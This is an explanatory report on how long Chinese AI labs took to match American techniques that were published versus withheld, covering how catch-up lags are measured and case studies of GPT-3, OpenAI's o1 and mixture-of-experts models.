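# Did Withheld AI Techniques Take Chinese Labs Longer to Match Than Published Ones?

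## What does it mean to publish or withhold an AI technique?

Most of the AI systems in the news are large neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers. A lab trains a network by running it on huge quantities of text, images or video and correcting the numbers a little at a time until the outputs improve. Since 2020, American labs have been the first to show most of the major new capabilities, and Chinese labs have matched many of them months or years later. In this report, the originator is the lab that first demonstrates a capability in public, a follower is a lab that later matches it, and the catch-up lag is the time between the two events. Some originators described their methods in papers that a competitor could work from, while others launched a product and withheld the method. If secrecy works, followers should have taken longer to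 match the withheld methods than the published ones.

To make a model, a lab needs compute (specialised chips and the time to run them), training data, and technique. Technique is knowing how to lay out the network, order and configure the stages of training, clean and mix the data, and keep thousands of chips busy on one job. Training produces the model's weights, the numbers adjusted during training, which fit in a file. Anyone with the file and enough hardware can run the model, but the file doesn't show how to train a better one. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, uses "algorithmic insights" to mean roughly what technique means here, and notes that nobody can secure these insights as a single digital object. They are spread across source code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and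 an employee can reveal some of them in a brief conversation.

### What each kind of release gives away

Labs make their work public in several forms, which differ a good deal in what a follower can learn from them.

| Release | What outsiders learn about the technique | Do they get the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Paper or technical report | Anything from a complete recipe to almost nothing | No |
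| Code | The design, and often the training procedure, in exact form | No |
| Weights | The design, which users need in order to run the file; little about data or training | Yes |
| API | Only what they can infer from the model's answers | No |
| Product demonstration | That the thing is possible, and roughly how well it works | No |

An API (application programming interface) lets outside developers send requests to a model that stays on its owner's servers. Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues note in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that published code lowers the cost of reproducing and extending a result, and that published weights lower it much further. That is clearly right for a university group that wants to study or adapt an existing model, but a good paper is probably worth more than the weights to a lab that wants to train its own successor to that model.

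Everyday use of the term "open source" blurs this distinction. Companies that call a model open source mostly mean they have released its weights, as People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) explains. A lab can release the weights and still withhold its data and training steps.

Even a bare demonstration shows competitors that a goal is reachable, and so that money spent pursuing it need not be wasted. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which other runners managed soon after the first had done it. One of its examples is AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came fairly close to reproducing it within seven months, before DeepMind had published the method. But the team already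 knew some high-level facts about the network's design, so the example doesn't show how much they were helped by those facts and how much by knowing that the system worked.

### Three disclosure levels

A "technical report" may explain how to reproduce a technique or merely promote it, so the form of a release is a poor guide to how much the developer disclosed. A better test is whether a competent lab could rebuild the technique from the public material. This test gives three levels of disclosure: full method, partial method and results only.

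When a paper disclosed a method in full, a competent lab could rebuild it. *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021) describes a Google mixture-of-experts model, a design in which each token (a word or piece of a word) passes through only a few of many sub-networks, so that parameters grow faster than computation. The paper gives the equations, pseudocode and even minor settings, such as the strength of the term that spreads tokens evenly across the sub-networks, which was set to 0.01 after trials of values from 0.1 to 0.00001. Google also released the code and, later, the trained weights. Another lab still needed chips and engineers to reproduce the model, but it did not have to guess at the method.

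Partial method disclosure names the main components of a method but leaves out the settings, data or training steps. OpenAI's *Video generation models as world simulators* (2024) explains that Sora, its video generator, compresses video, divides the result into small blocks of space and time, and trains a diffusion transformer, a type of neural network, to recover clean blocks from noisy ones. It also explains that OpenAI used a second model to write detailed captions for the training videos. OpenAI stated that it had left out the model and implementation details. Competitors therefore knew which earlier published work to start from, but not how large the model was or what data it was trained on.

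The lowest level, results only, covers scores, demonstrations or a product released with almost nothing on how the originator made it. The standard example is OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). It has pages of exam results, but OpenAI withheld the architecture, model size, hardware, training compute, data construction and training method, citing competition and safety. OpenAI did confirm that GPT-4 was a Transformer (the network design behind nearly all language models) trained to predict the next token and then tuned on human feedback. Every serious competitor already used these ingredients, so confirming them narrowed the search very little. GPT-4 is therefore classed here as results only, although one could argue that naming any ingredients puts it a level higher, in partial method. The border between the two levels depends on whether the named ingredients were new to competitors.

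Weights are separate from all three levels, as GPT-3 shows. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) gives the layer sizes, learning settings and training mixture of OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter language model. Some details are vague (two of the datasets appear only as "internet-based books corpora"), but a well-funded lab had enough to rebuild the technique. OpenAI did not publish the weights. It had released its previous model, GPT-2, in stages, and published the full weights after seeing no significant misuse, according to its later comment to the NTIA, a US government agency. GPT-3 instead became the company's first commercial product, available through an API. OpenAI's first stated reason for using an API was to fund its continuing work. It also argued that an API "feels inherently safer" because the owner can adjust access after release, in a passage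 reproduced in VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches an API to commercialize its research*. For a Chinese lab trying to match GPT-3, the technique was therefore published, even though the weights were not.

### From publishing to withholding

Besiroglu and colleagues list several reasons for firms to publish their research, including recruitment, technical reputation, marketing and stopping a rival from patenting the same idea. But firms also want to keep competitors from profiting from their work. Industry was already less open than academia before the large commercial products arrived. From 94 papers that presented new models at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that a team wholly from industry was about 32 percentage points less likely to release its code than a wholly academic team. Even so, code release was becoming more common up to 2021, when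 their sample ends.

The leading labs then quickly became more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-3's method in 2020 and Google published the Switch Transformer's in 2021, but by March 2023 OpenAI was withholding nearly everything about GPT-4. Albergotti (2024), in *Tech companies go dark about AI advances. That’s a problem for innovation*, dated the change to OpenAI's launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, which set off a race for customers. He reported that top firms were asking employees to keep their achievements secret and, in some cases, to stop publishing papers altogether. Google had shared little about how Gemini, its most advanced family of models, worked. Anthropic said that it would keep publishing its safety research but withhold findings about capabilities. Meta was the exception, with public research and a partly open model family, Llama. A Stanford policy manager told Albergotti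 that the large companies still published many papers, but that these were less likely to reveal how the most advanced models worked.

Several Chinese labs moved toward openness instead. In 2024 and 2025, DeepSeek published detailed reports on its methods, including a way to reduce the memory a model needs while it runs and a cheaper procedure for training by trial and error. Alibaba and Moonshot AI also published technical reports. The Decoder's *China captured the global lead in open-weight AI development during 2025* summarises an analysis by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI that lists more than a dozen Chinese organisations openly releasing strong models, including Baidu, whose chief executive had earlier argued for closed models. The labs' motives were at least partly those that Besiroglu and colleagues describe. According to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed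 Source*, Chinese developers won attention and users around the world with models that were weaker than the best American ones but open to varying degrees.

By late 2026 this pattern holds only in part. In the spring ChinaTalk reported that Alibaba had launched two new models solely as hosted services and that Z.ai was keeping GLM-5-Turbo closed, as Baidu was with ERNIE 5.0. The leading Chinese video generators, ByteDance's Seedance 2.0 and Kuaishou's Kling 3.0, were also proprietary. ChinaTalk attributed this to the companies' need for revenue and to their having far less investment than their American rivals. Thorbecke, in *Why China can’t quit ‘open’ AI*, thought it too early to treat Alibaba as typical, and events this autumn have so far supported her view. In November 2026 Moonshot released the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro for anyone to download. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s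 AI ambitions are under threat*, it is the leading Chinese model on one widely used index, with 47 points against 65 for the best public American model. This evidence concerns only weights, and it is harder to establish whether Chinese labs still explain their training as fully as DeepSeek did in 2025.

American labs have meanwhile become more guarded. They now obscure their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Tom's Hardware reports that in October Anthropic described stronger defences against distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. According to Epoch AI, Meta was also backing away from open releases by April 2026, although it apparently meant to offer open versions of its next models eventually.

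### What is secrecy worth?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued for secrecy in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness. He estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result roughly threefold each year. At that rate, a two-year lead in algorithms is equivalent to having ten times a rival's compute, and a four-year lead to having a hundred times. He expected American labs to be years ahead by default, and concluded that algorithmic secrets, if well kept, would matter more than a cluster of chips 10 or 100 times larger. By comparison, he estimated that American export controls on chips perhaps tripled Chinese labs' compute costs.

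Another part of Aschenbrenner's argument does not depend on that rate. He believed that labs were about to run out of useful text to train on, and that past this "data wall" more compute would bring no improvement without a new technique, probably involving trial-and-error learning or machine-generated data. A country without the technique would therefore be unable to improve its models, however many chips it bought. He accounted for the good open models of 2024 by arguing that their makers could build on ideas labs had published in earlier years, including mixture-of-experts. Because the leading labs had since stopped publishing, he expected the gap to widen.

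Aschenbrenner's historical example is the atomic bomb. In 1940 the physicist Enrico Fermi reluctantly agreed not to publish his measurements on graphite, which suggested that graphite would work in a reactor. The German physicist Walther Bothe then made a faulty measurement, had no published figure to check it against, and steered the German project towards heavy water, a wrong turn that Aschenbrenner considers decisive. The case is unusual, since the secrecy mattered only because Bothe had made a mistake. The compute arithmetic has a comparable weakness, because it counts every withheld improvement as an advantage, which is right only if followers discover none of them on their own.

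Epoch AI instead emphasizes compute, which it argues is the largest factor in who can compete at the frontier. Copied techniques, it says, probably cannot make up for having ten times less compute. If both sides adopt an improvement, the tenfold gap remains, and ideas flow in both directions between labs with more compute and labs with less. Copying also takes time. A lab that understood a new method on the day of its release would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the originator would keep advancing during that time. Epoch AI calls its evidence limited and allows that a large algorithmic breakthrough could overturn its conclusion.

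Epoch AI asks whether having a technique is enough to catch up, while Aschenbrenner asks whether lacking it is enough to fall behind, so both could be right. But their positions imply different lags. If withheld techniques are as valuable as Aschenbrenner thinks, Chinese labs should have taken noticeably longer to match them than to match published ones. If compute matters most, the lag should depend mainly on access to chips and much less on disclosure. A short lag for a withheld technique would not refute Aschenbrenner outright, because he also thought security at American labs was so poor that their key breakthroughs would leak to China within 12 to 24 months. It would count against the idea that declining to publish, without much tighter security, produces a long lead.

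## How is a catch-up lag measured?

A catch-up lag is the time between the originator's first public demonstration of a technique and the follower's match. Both dates depend on what counts as a demonstration or a match, so reasonable choices can give a lag of two months or ten months for the same technique.

### Choosing the two dates

Labs often announce a model's results first, then give some users a preview, and then release the model generally. OpenAI's o3 is a reasoning model, which is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI announced it on 20 December 2024 and released it on 16 April 2025, according to the model table that Epoch AI published with its comparison of American and Chinese models. The two dates are 117 days apart, so counting from the announcement instead of the release adds almost four months to any lag measured against o3.

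Here the lag starts at the first public demonstration, even if that was only a preview or an announcement with results, because competitors can start work then, before they can use the model themselves. The drawback is that outsiders cannot check an announcement. The lag ends with the follower's first public model that meets the match criterion, the test a model must pass to count as having caught up.

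Neither date marks when a lab first had the technique working. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, a newsletter article by the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026), reports that Anthropic's staff had access to its Mythos Preview model from 24 February 2026, 42 days before the public launch. The article adds that the February version may not have been the same model. Public dates miss this head start, so they understate the originator's lead unless the follower also delayed its release for as long.

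### What counts as a match

The loosest criterion is first imitation, which a follower meets by releasing any model that does the same kind of thing as the original, however badly. This criterion gives the earliest date and is useful for judging whether a lab has understood the idea, but it is a poor test of whether the lab has caught up.

A stricter criterion is an equal score on a benchmark, a standard set of test questions or tasks. The measured lag then depends on the benchmark. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3 in July 2026, it published results on 35 benchmarks. K3 beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, then 49 days old, on 30 of them. scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 tested vision or agentic work (multi-step tasks that a model carries out with tools), while none tested long inputs and hardly any tested mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics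 problems that Moonshot left out, K3 was still behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months old. K3's lag was therefore under two months on most of Moonshot's chosen benchmarks, but over seven months on FrontierMath.

The measured lag also depends on who runs the test. A student research project, SPAR (2026), found that labs' own scores were on average 5 percentage points higher than independent ones, with no significant difference between American and Chinese labs. This inflation roughly cancels if both sides report their own scores, but it shortens the measured lag if a follower's own score is compared with an independent score for the originator.

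The strictest criterion is equal broad capability, which requires some way of combining many benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score per model, does this with a method from educational testing called item response theory. The index rests on a formula for the score that model *m* should get on benchmark *b*:

$$\text{score}_{m,b} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}}$$

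Here *C* is the model's capability and *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, the capability at which a model would score 50%. The slope *a* is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. Epoch AI fits all three to the published results at once, so a model can have an ECI without results on every benchmark. Epoch AI fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, a score of 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, a score of 150.

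### When no follower has caught up yet

When a capability has an originator's date but no follower's date, the lag is known only to exceed the time elapsed so far. Statisticians call such a lag right-censored. For example, no Chinese model had surpassed o3 in Epoch AI's comparison, whose newest model dates from 17 December 2025. As of that day, o3's lag should be recorded as "more than 245 days" from its release. Leaving o3 out would have removed one of the longest lags from the sample, and recording 245 days as the final lag would have understated it. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came out on 27 January 2026, 286 days after o3, and scores above it in the table Epoch AI published that May.

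DeepSeek-V3.2, from 1 December 2025, also moved closer to o3 in Epoch AI's later scores. It was more than two points below o3 in the first table but is less than one point below it in the second. If a difference of less than a point counts as a tie, a Chinese model had already matched o3 by the time the first table appeared.

Dropping every technique that followers haven't yet matched would tend to remove long lags from the withheld group and make secrecy look less effective than it was. Labs have withheld more since late 2022, so the withheld techniques are newer on the whole, and more of them may be unmatched simply because followers have had less time. If there were hundreds of cases, one could use survival analysis, which medical researchers use to estimate survival times while some patients are still alive. With only a handful, the best one can do is report the time elapsed so far as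 a minimum lag and keep the unmatched cases in the comparison.

### Epoch AI's measure of the gap between the US and China

Epoch AI has applied one rule to every leading model since 2023. Its calculation has four steps:

1. For each country, Epoch AI lists the models that had that country's highest ECI when they came out. It drops the first on each list, Meta's LLaMA-65B and Baichuan's Baichuan1-7B, because its data begin only in January 2023 and these two were probably not at the true frontier.
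2. For each day, it takes the ECI of the best Chinese model available.
3. It then finds the last time the leading American model was no better than that, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The time elapsed since then is the gap for that day.
4. It averages the gap over all the days on which both countries have a score.

The gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to 14. The 14-month gap ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first surpassed GPT-4.

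The third step doesn't make clear which date a lag is counted from, and the choice makes a large difference for DeepSeek's reasoning model R1, which came out on 20 January 2025 and scores 139.33 in the table. The best American model of the previous autumn was OpenAI's o1-mini, released on 12 September 2024, which scores 136.44. OpenAI then released the full version of o1, its first reasoning model, which scores 142.28 and which Epoch AI dates to 5 December. On R1's release day, the gap was 46 days if counted from the release of o1, which put the American frontier out of R1's reach, or 130 days if counted from the release of o1-mini, the last leading American model that R1 could equal. Epoch AI apparently used the second method, since 46 days is far below the reported minimum of four months.

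The daily gap also grows by a day each day until a better Chinese model appears. Under the second reading, it rose from 130 days when R1 came out to 257 days on 27 May 2025. The next day DeepSeek released an update, R1-0528, which came within a point of o1, and the gap fell to 174 days. Epoch AI's average includes the waits between releases, while a catch-up lag is measured only on the day of the match. The seven-month figure is therefore a good guide to how far behind Chinese labs usually were, but it is not an average of catch-up lags.

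Later estimates compare slightly different groups of models. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026), published by Epoch AI, compares models with downloadable weights to closed ones, using data up to 28 May 2026. Nearly all the leading Chinese models have open weights, so this comparison overlaps with measures of the Chinese lag, but the two are not interchangeable. An earlier edition from Epoch AI put the average lag of open models at three months for January 2023 to October 2025, against seven for Chinese models over nearly the same period. The open models' lag was presumably shorter partly because that group included American models such as Meta's Llama.

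Edwards and Emberson also used a more lenient criterion for a match. They resampled the benchmark results many times, recalculated the index each time, and counted an open model as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of the samples. The average lag is four months under this criterion and six months if the open model must simply have the higher score.

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) used its own 16 benchmarks and a similar statistical method, and estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported an Epoch AI estimate that Z.ai's GLM 5.3 was six to seven months behind Claude Opus 5.5. Because the estimates define the lag differently, their spread from four to eight months is not evidence that the gap changed during 2026.

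### Nearest models and trend lines

A follower's score rarely equals an originator's exactly, and scaling01 describes two ways to handle this. One is to count the lag from the releases of the frontier models scoring just below and just above the follower, which give an upper and a lower bound respectively. Kimi K3's estimated ECI fell between those of GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, which put it 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. The range is narrow because the two American models came out a month apart. R1's range is much wider, from 46 to 130 days, because o1-mini and o1 came out 12 weeks apart.

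The other way is to fit a trend line to each country's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines. This gives a lag of 6.1 months for K3. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both countries alike and shows whether the gap is growing. But scaling01 concedes that the result depends on the type of curve fitted and that the method hides breaks in the trend.

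Hiding breaks in the trend is a serious fault here, because an important new technique is likely to cause one. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 ECI points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A single line fitted to the whole period would spread the effect of reasoning over years before reasoning models existed.

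K3's measured lag depended more on the index than on which of these two methods was used. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which heavily weights agentic tasks and short coding problems, the nearest-model range was only 1.2 to 1.6 months and the trend-line gap was 2.9 months.

All these gaps measure how long ago the frontier was at the follower's current level. A catch-up lag is the time from the launch of one originator's model until a follower matches it. The two can differ widely. When K3 was five or six months behind by the first kind of measure, scaling01's trend lines implied that Chinese labs would need 11 months from the launch of Mythos Preview to match it.

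News reports often give the gap as a difference in scores instead. The Straits Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* cites a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate from October 2026 that the best Chinese models were 3% behind, based on scores of 81.1 and 83.4 on the LiveBench benchmark. Converting such a gap into time requires knowing how fast the leading score is rising. For example, a gap of 8 ECI points equals about seven months if the leading score rises 14 points a year, but 16 months if it rises 6 points a year.

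### Why a general index cannot isolate one technique

A model's ECI depends on its size, its training data and every technique its makers used. A lab can therefore match another lab's score without having that lab's technique, or learn the technique and still score lower because the rest of its model is weaker.

By the index alone, a lab could have caught up with o1-preview without building a reasoning model. In Epoch AI's May 2026 table, o1-preview, the first version of o1 that OpenAI released, scores 135.97. GPT-4.5, a very large OpenAI model that does not reason at length before answering, scores 137.71, and DeepSeek's March 2025 update of V3, also not a reasoning model, scores 137.19.

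To count as matching a particular technique, a follower's model must use the same kind of technique and perform about as well. The ECI can help compare performance for language models but not for video generators, which need their own test.

### The lag for o1 under four criteria

OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek followed with R1-Lite-Preview on 20 November, R1 on 20 January 2025 and R1-0528 on 28 May. Alibaba released a reasoning version of its Qwen3 model on 25 July. The scores below come from Epoch AI's May 2026 table, where the full o1 scores 142.83.

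| Match criterion | Chinese model | Days since o1-preview | Days since the model being matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A public model of the same kind | R1-Lite-Preview | 69 | 69 |
| ECI above o1-preview | R1 (139.86) | 130 | 130 |
| ECI within 1 point of the full o1 | R1-0528 (142.19) | 258 | 174 |
| ECI above the full o1 | Qwen3-235B-Thinking (145.81) | 316 | 232 |

The lag more than quadruples between the loosest criterion and the strictest, although the technique and the originator stay the same. Part of the increase comes from changing the target, since the full o1 came out 84 days after o1-preview. The last column is fairer to the followers because it measures the lag from the release of the OpenAI model being matched, but even there the lag more than triples. A comparison between published and withheld techniques could easily produce a difference this large by accident if it used first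 imitation for one group and equal capability for the other.

The lag also depends on which stages of release are compared. OpenAI released o1-preview 69 days before DeepSeek's preview, and the full o1 46 days before the full R1. The 130-day figure is longer because it runs from o1-preview to the full R1. It is still reasonable to use, since R1 outscored o1-preview and the count starts when competitors first saw that such a model was possible.

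The choice of which edition of the Epoch AI table to use could also change the measured lag. In the December 2025 edition, the original DeepSeek-V3, released on 26 December 2024, and its March 2025 update have the same score, 136.51. That is above o1-preview's score in the same table, so V3 would appear to have caught up after 105 days, even though it is not a reasoning model. Epoch AI later scored the two versions separately, and the original V3 fell to 133.13, below o1-preview.

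The scores are uncertain even within one edition. The May 2026 table gives R1 a range of 137.4 to 145.2 and the full o1 a range of 139.8 to 148.7. Under the lenient criterion Edwards and Emberson used, this overlap might be enough to count R1 as having matched the full o1 on the day R1 came out.

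## How long did Chinese labs take to use published methods?

Chinese labs took from a few weeks to more than three years to make good use of methods that other labs had published. The times for GPT-3, mixture-of-experts and long context (a model's ability to use inputs of 100,000 tokens or more) span most of that range. The labs were slow when they lacked chips and training software, and slowest when nobody had yet shown that a method was worth a large training run. They rarely had trouble understanding the published work.

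### GPT-3

OpenAI published the GPT-3 paper on 28 May 2020. Its main finding was that a large enough language model can do a new task without further training, after reading a few examples in its prompt (few-shot learning) or just an instruction (zero-shot learning).

Eleven months later, *PanGu-α* (Zeng, Ren and colleagues, 2021) described a Chinese-language model with 207 billion parameters, compared with GPT-3's 175 billion. The evidence supports only equality in size, although the press treated the model as a possible equal, as in VentureBeat's *Huawei trained the Chinese-language equivalent of GPT-3*. The training loss, which measures how badly a model predicts the next token, was still falling when training stopped, and Zeng and colleagues called their models under-trained. They ran the few-shot tests only on smaller versions with 2.6 and 13 billion parameters. How much training the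 large model had is also unclear. A compute figure that another Chinese team later published implies a little over 40 billion tokens, about a seventh of GPT-3's 300 billion, but the training steps and batch sizes in the PanGu-α paper imply about 400 billion.

That other team was from Inspur, a Chinese server maker. Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Yuan 1.0*, presented a 245-billion-parameter model in October 2021, 16 months after GPT-3. They put its training compute at 4,095 petaflop-days, against 3,640 for GPT-3. (A petaflop-day is a day's work for a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second.) But the two figures count different things. OpenAI counted about six operations per parameter for each training token. Wu and colleagues counted eight, because their software saved memory by throwing away intermediate results and calculating them again. The repeated work is real, but the model learns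 nothing extra from it. At six operations, Yuan's figure is

$$\frac{6 \times (180 \times 10^9\ \text{tokens}) \times (245.73 \times 10^9\ \text{parameters})}{8.64 \times 10^{19}} \approx 3{,}070\ \text{petaflop-days}$$

so Yuan had about 16% less training than GPT-3, where the published figures suggest 12% more.

Wu and colleagues also reported a lower training loss than GPT-3's, 1.64 against 1.73. The comparison means little because loss per token depends on the language and on how developers split text into tokens. Their result closest to GPT-3's came from a survey in which 83 people tried to tell Yuan's writing from human writing and were right 49% of the time, no better than guessing. Wu and colleagues chose the 24 samples themselves, and nine were couplets or poems. Yuan was probably close to GPT-3 in Chinese, given the similar compute, but they did not test both models on the same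 tasks.

Tsinghua University announced GLM-130B on 4 August 2022, after the startup Zhipu AI had paid for the computing. The model is bilingual, so its developers could run the English tests used for GPT-3. Tsinghua University's *GLM-130B* reports a score 0.9 points above GPT-3's on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 5 points above it on LAMBADA, which tests predicting the last word of a passage. These are the developers' own results, and the MMLU lead would disappear if they were inflated by anything like the 5 points that SPAR later found to be typical. A tie would still count as a match, so GLM-130B is the first of the three models with direct evidence of matching GPT-3. That comparison is with the 2020 version of GPT-3, and OpenAI was selling improved versions by 2022.

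GovAI's *Trends in China's LLMs* gives a more favorable estimate of Chinese progress, partly because it uses parameter counts as a rough proxy for performance. It places both PanGu-α and Yuan within a year of GPT-3, although Yuan's paper came out 16 months after GPT-3's. The proxy is questionable because, according to Tsinghua University, GLM-130B beat Baidu's ERNIE 3.0 Titan, a model twice its size, by about 24% on seven Chinese zero-shot tests.

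The Chinese lag for GPT-3 was therefore 11 months by size alone, 16 months if Yuan's compute is accepted as evidence of equal ability, and 26 months if the Chinese model must match GPT-3's scores. Followers outside China were not much faster to match those scores, though 26 months looks long for a published method.

| Model | Developer | Months from GPT-3's paper to public announcement | Compared with GPT-3 |
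|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | Huawei and partners, China | 11 | Larger, but under-trained |
| Jurassic-1-Jumbo | AI21 Labs, Israel | 14 | Similar |
| Yuan 1.0 | Inspur, China | 16 | Similar compute, no shared tests |
| Gopher | DeepMind, UK | 18 | Better |
| OPT-175B | Meta, US | 23 | About equal |
| GLM-130B | Tsinghua and Zhipu AI, China | 26 | About equal or slightly better |

### What the GPT-3 paper saved its followers

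The Chinese teams clearly worked from OpenAI's GPT-3 paper. Zeng and colleagues trained a classifier to filter out poor web pages and cited its appendix for the procedure. Wu and colleagues packed several documents into each 2,048-token training sequence, as OpenAI had, and used the same weight decay and optimiser constants, so they didn't have to find these settings by trial and error.

But GPT-3's paper did not supply much of what Zeng and colleagues needed. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English, so a Chinese-language model needed a new collection. They started with nearly 80 terabytes of raw text and kept 1.1 terabytes. Their web pages ran to December 2020, which suggests that the large model's training began at least seven months after GPT-3's paper. OpenAI had also kept its training software private. Storing PanGu-α took around 750 gigabytes, while a single processor had 30 to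 40 gigabytes of memory, so the team had to combine five ways of dividing the job among 2,048 Huawei chips. Partway through training, they moved half of the chips to other experiments.

In 2022, Ben Cottier tried to measure what held followers back, in a study for Rethink Priorities called *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*. He spent about 500 hours on it, consulted around 30 experts and wrote case studies of nine models, including GPT-3. Seven of the nine counted as "GPT-3-like", meaning they were similar to GPT-3 in design and purpose, used at least 10²³ operations in training, and performed at least as well. For each model, he recorded the cost, the team size and what the developers had published. Many of the numbers are his own estimates, and he warns that some could be wrong by a factor of ten.

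Cottier's first headline lag, seven months, is how long DeepMind took to develop Gopher, a better model than GPT-3. The development date comes from a line in Gopher's documentation. DeepMind didn't announce Gopher until December 2021, which makes the public lag 18 months. The second headline lag, 23 months, is for Meta's OPT-175B, the first successful attempt to copy GPT-3 deliberately. Its accuracy was about 2% lower on average than GPT-3's on the 14 benchmarks reported for both models. Cottier estimates that OpenAI also delayed publication, holding the GPT-3 paper back for four months.

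In the cases Cottier studied, the main obstacle was getting enough compute, followed by finding engineers who knew how to train at that scale. He estimates that the final training run cost about $12 million for GPT-3 and $1.7 million for OPT-175B two years later, a drop partly due to better chips. In an average project, computing cost about 16 times as much as salaries. Published details saved little by comparison. He estimates that knowing all of a model's settings cuts a follower's compute bill by 8% (90% interval: 1% to 20%), and that the lack of public training code delayed Meta by about two weeks and EleutherAI, a volunteer research group with fewer resources, by about two months.

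Cottier also estimates that if OpenAI had not published GPT-3 or the scaling laws behind it (the finding that a model's loss falls predictably as size, data and compute grow), another lab would have discovered one or the other in about six months, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months. This is a rare direct estimate of the delay secrecy would have caused, but it rests on judgement and covers only the time until the first lab rediscovered either result. That lab would probably have been DeepMind or Google, which already had the chips and engineers. A Chinese lab would still have had to build its dataset and software afterwards, and the Chinese lag includes that time.

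The estimate also assumes that nobody outside OpenAI would have known of the result. But OpenAI opened its API in June 2020, and Cottier ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities as the factor that most sped up followers. If OpenAI had launched the API without the paper, competitors would still have seen what the model could do, and the extra delay would probably have been shorter than six months.

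### Mixture-of-experts

Chinese labs waited much longer to make good use of mixture-of-experts, although Google had published the method in detail. In an ordinary "dense" network, every token passes through all the parameters. In a mixture-of-experts layer, a small router picks the few sub-networks, called experts, that process each token. The router multiplies the token's internal representation *x* by a learned matrix, which gives each expert *i* a score *h*. It then converts the scores into weights that add up to one:

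$$p_i = \frac{e^{h_i}}{\sum_j e^{h_j}}$$

The layer runs only the *k* experts with the largest weights. If *T* is this chosen set and *Eᵢ(x)* is the output of expert *i*, the layer's output is

$$y = \sum_{i \in T} p_i\, E_i(x)$$

Suppose a layer has four experts and the router scores them 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for some token, which gives them weights of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. With *k* = 2, the layer runs only the first two experts and adds 0.61 times the first expert's output to 0.22 times the second's. (Some designs rescale the two weights to add up to one, which gives 0.73 and 0.27.) If each expert has a billion parameters, the layer stores four billion but uses only two billion for this token. With 64 experts, it would store 64 billion and still use two billion.

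Mixture-of-experts models are hard to train. The router can end up sending nearly all tokens to a few experts, so developers add a penalty for uneven use. The experts also sit on different chips, and tokens have to move between them at every mixture-of-experts layer.

Shazeer and colleagues at Google published the modern form of mixture-of-experts in January 2017, in *Outrageously Large Neural Networks*, with models of up to 137 billion parameters. In June 2020, Google's GShard used the method in a translation model with 600 billion parameters. In January 2021, the Switch Transformer simplified routing by sending each token to a single expert, and reached 1.6 trillion parameters.

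Chinese labs matched the Switch Transformer's size in less than five months. Google's tools for training this kind of model depended on its own hardware, so in March 2021 a Tsinghua team released FastMoE, free software for training them on ordinary graphics chips. Alibaba described a 100-billion-parameter version of its M6 model that same month and a trillion-parameter version on 31 May. The next day, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence announced WuDao 2.0, which had 1.75 trillion parameters, according to The Decoder.

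These enormous models had little influence on what Chinese labs built next, and *Yuan 1.0* helps explain why. Wu and colleagues cited GShard, the Switch Transformer, M6 and WuDao, and agreed that mixture-of-experts was an effective way to make a model larger. But developers were still adapting each of these models to a task with further training, as they had before GPT-3. Wu and colleagues knew of none that had been tested on zero-shot or few-shot learning, the abilities that made GPT-3 interesting. Inspur therefore built a dense model.

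Google filled that gap two months later, in December 2021, when it reported that GLaM, a mixture-of-experts model with 1.2 trillion parameters, did better overall than GPT-3 on 29 zero-shot and one-shot tasks and took about a third of the energy to train. Huawei built a trillion-parameter language model of this type, PanGu-Σ, in March 2023, but tested it mainly on Chinese tasks. DeepSeek-V2, from May 2024, was probably the first Chinese mixture-of-experts model that was clearly competitive with leading models from abroad.

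By then DeepSeek had improved the method. DeepSeekMoE, published in January 2024, split each expert into several smaller ones and ran proportionally more of them, which gave the router many more combinations to choose from without increasing computation. For example, choosing two of 16 experts allows 120 combinations, but splitting each expert into four and choosing eight of the resulting 64 allows about 4.4 billion. DeepSeekMoE also ran a few "shared" experts for every token, so that the others would not all have to learn the same common knowledge. DeepSeek-V2 had 236 billion parameters, of which each token used 21 billion. DeepSeek reported that it cost 42.5% less to train than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter dense model and performed about as well as the strongest open models of the time.

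The lag depends heavily on both the start date and the match criterion:

| Starting point | Months to the first trillion-parameter Chinese model (M6, May 2021) | Months to a competitive Chinese model (DeepSeek-V2, May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Shazeer and colleagues' paper, January 2017 | 52 | 87 |
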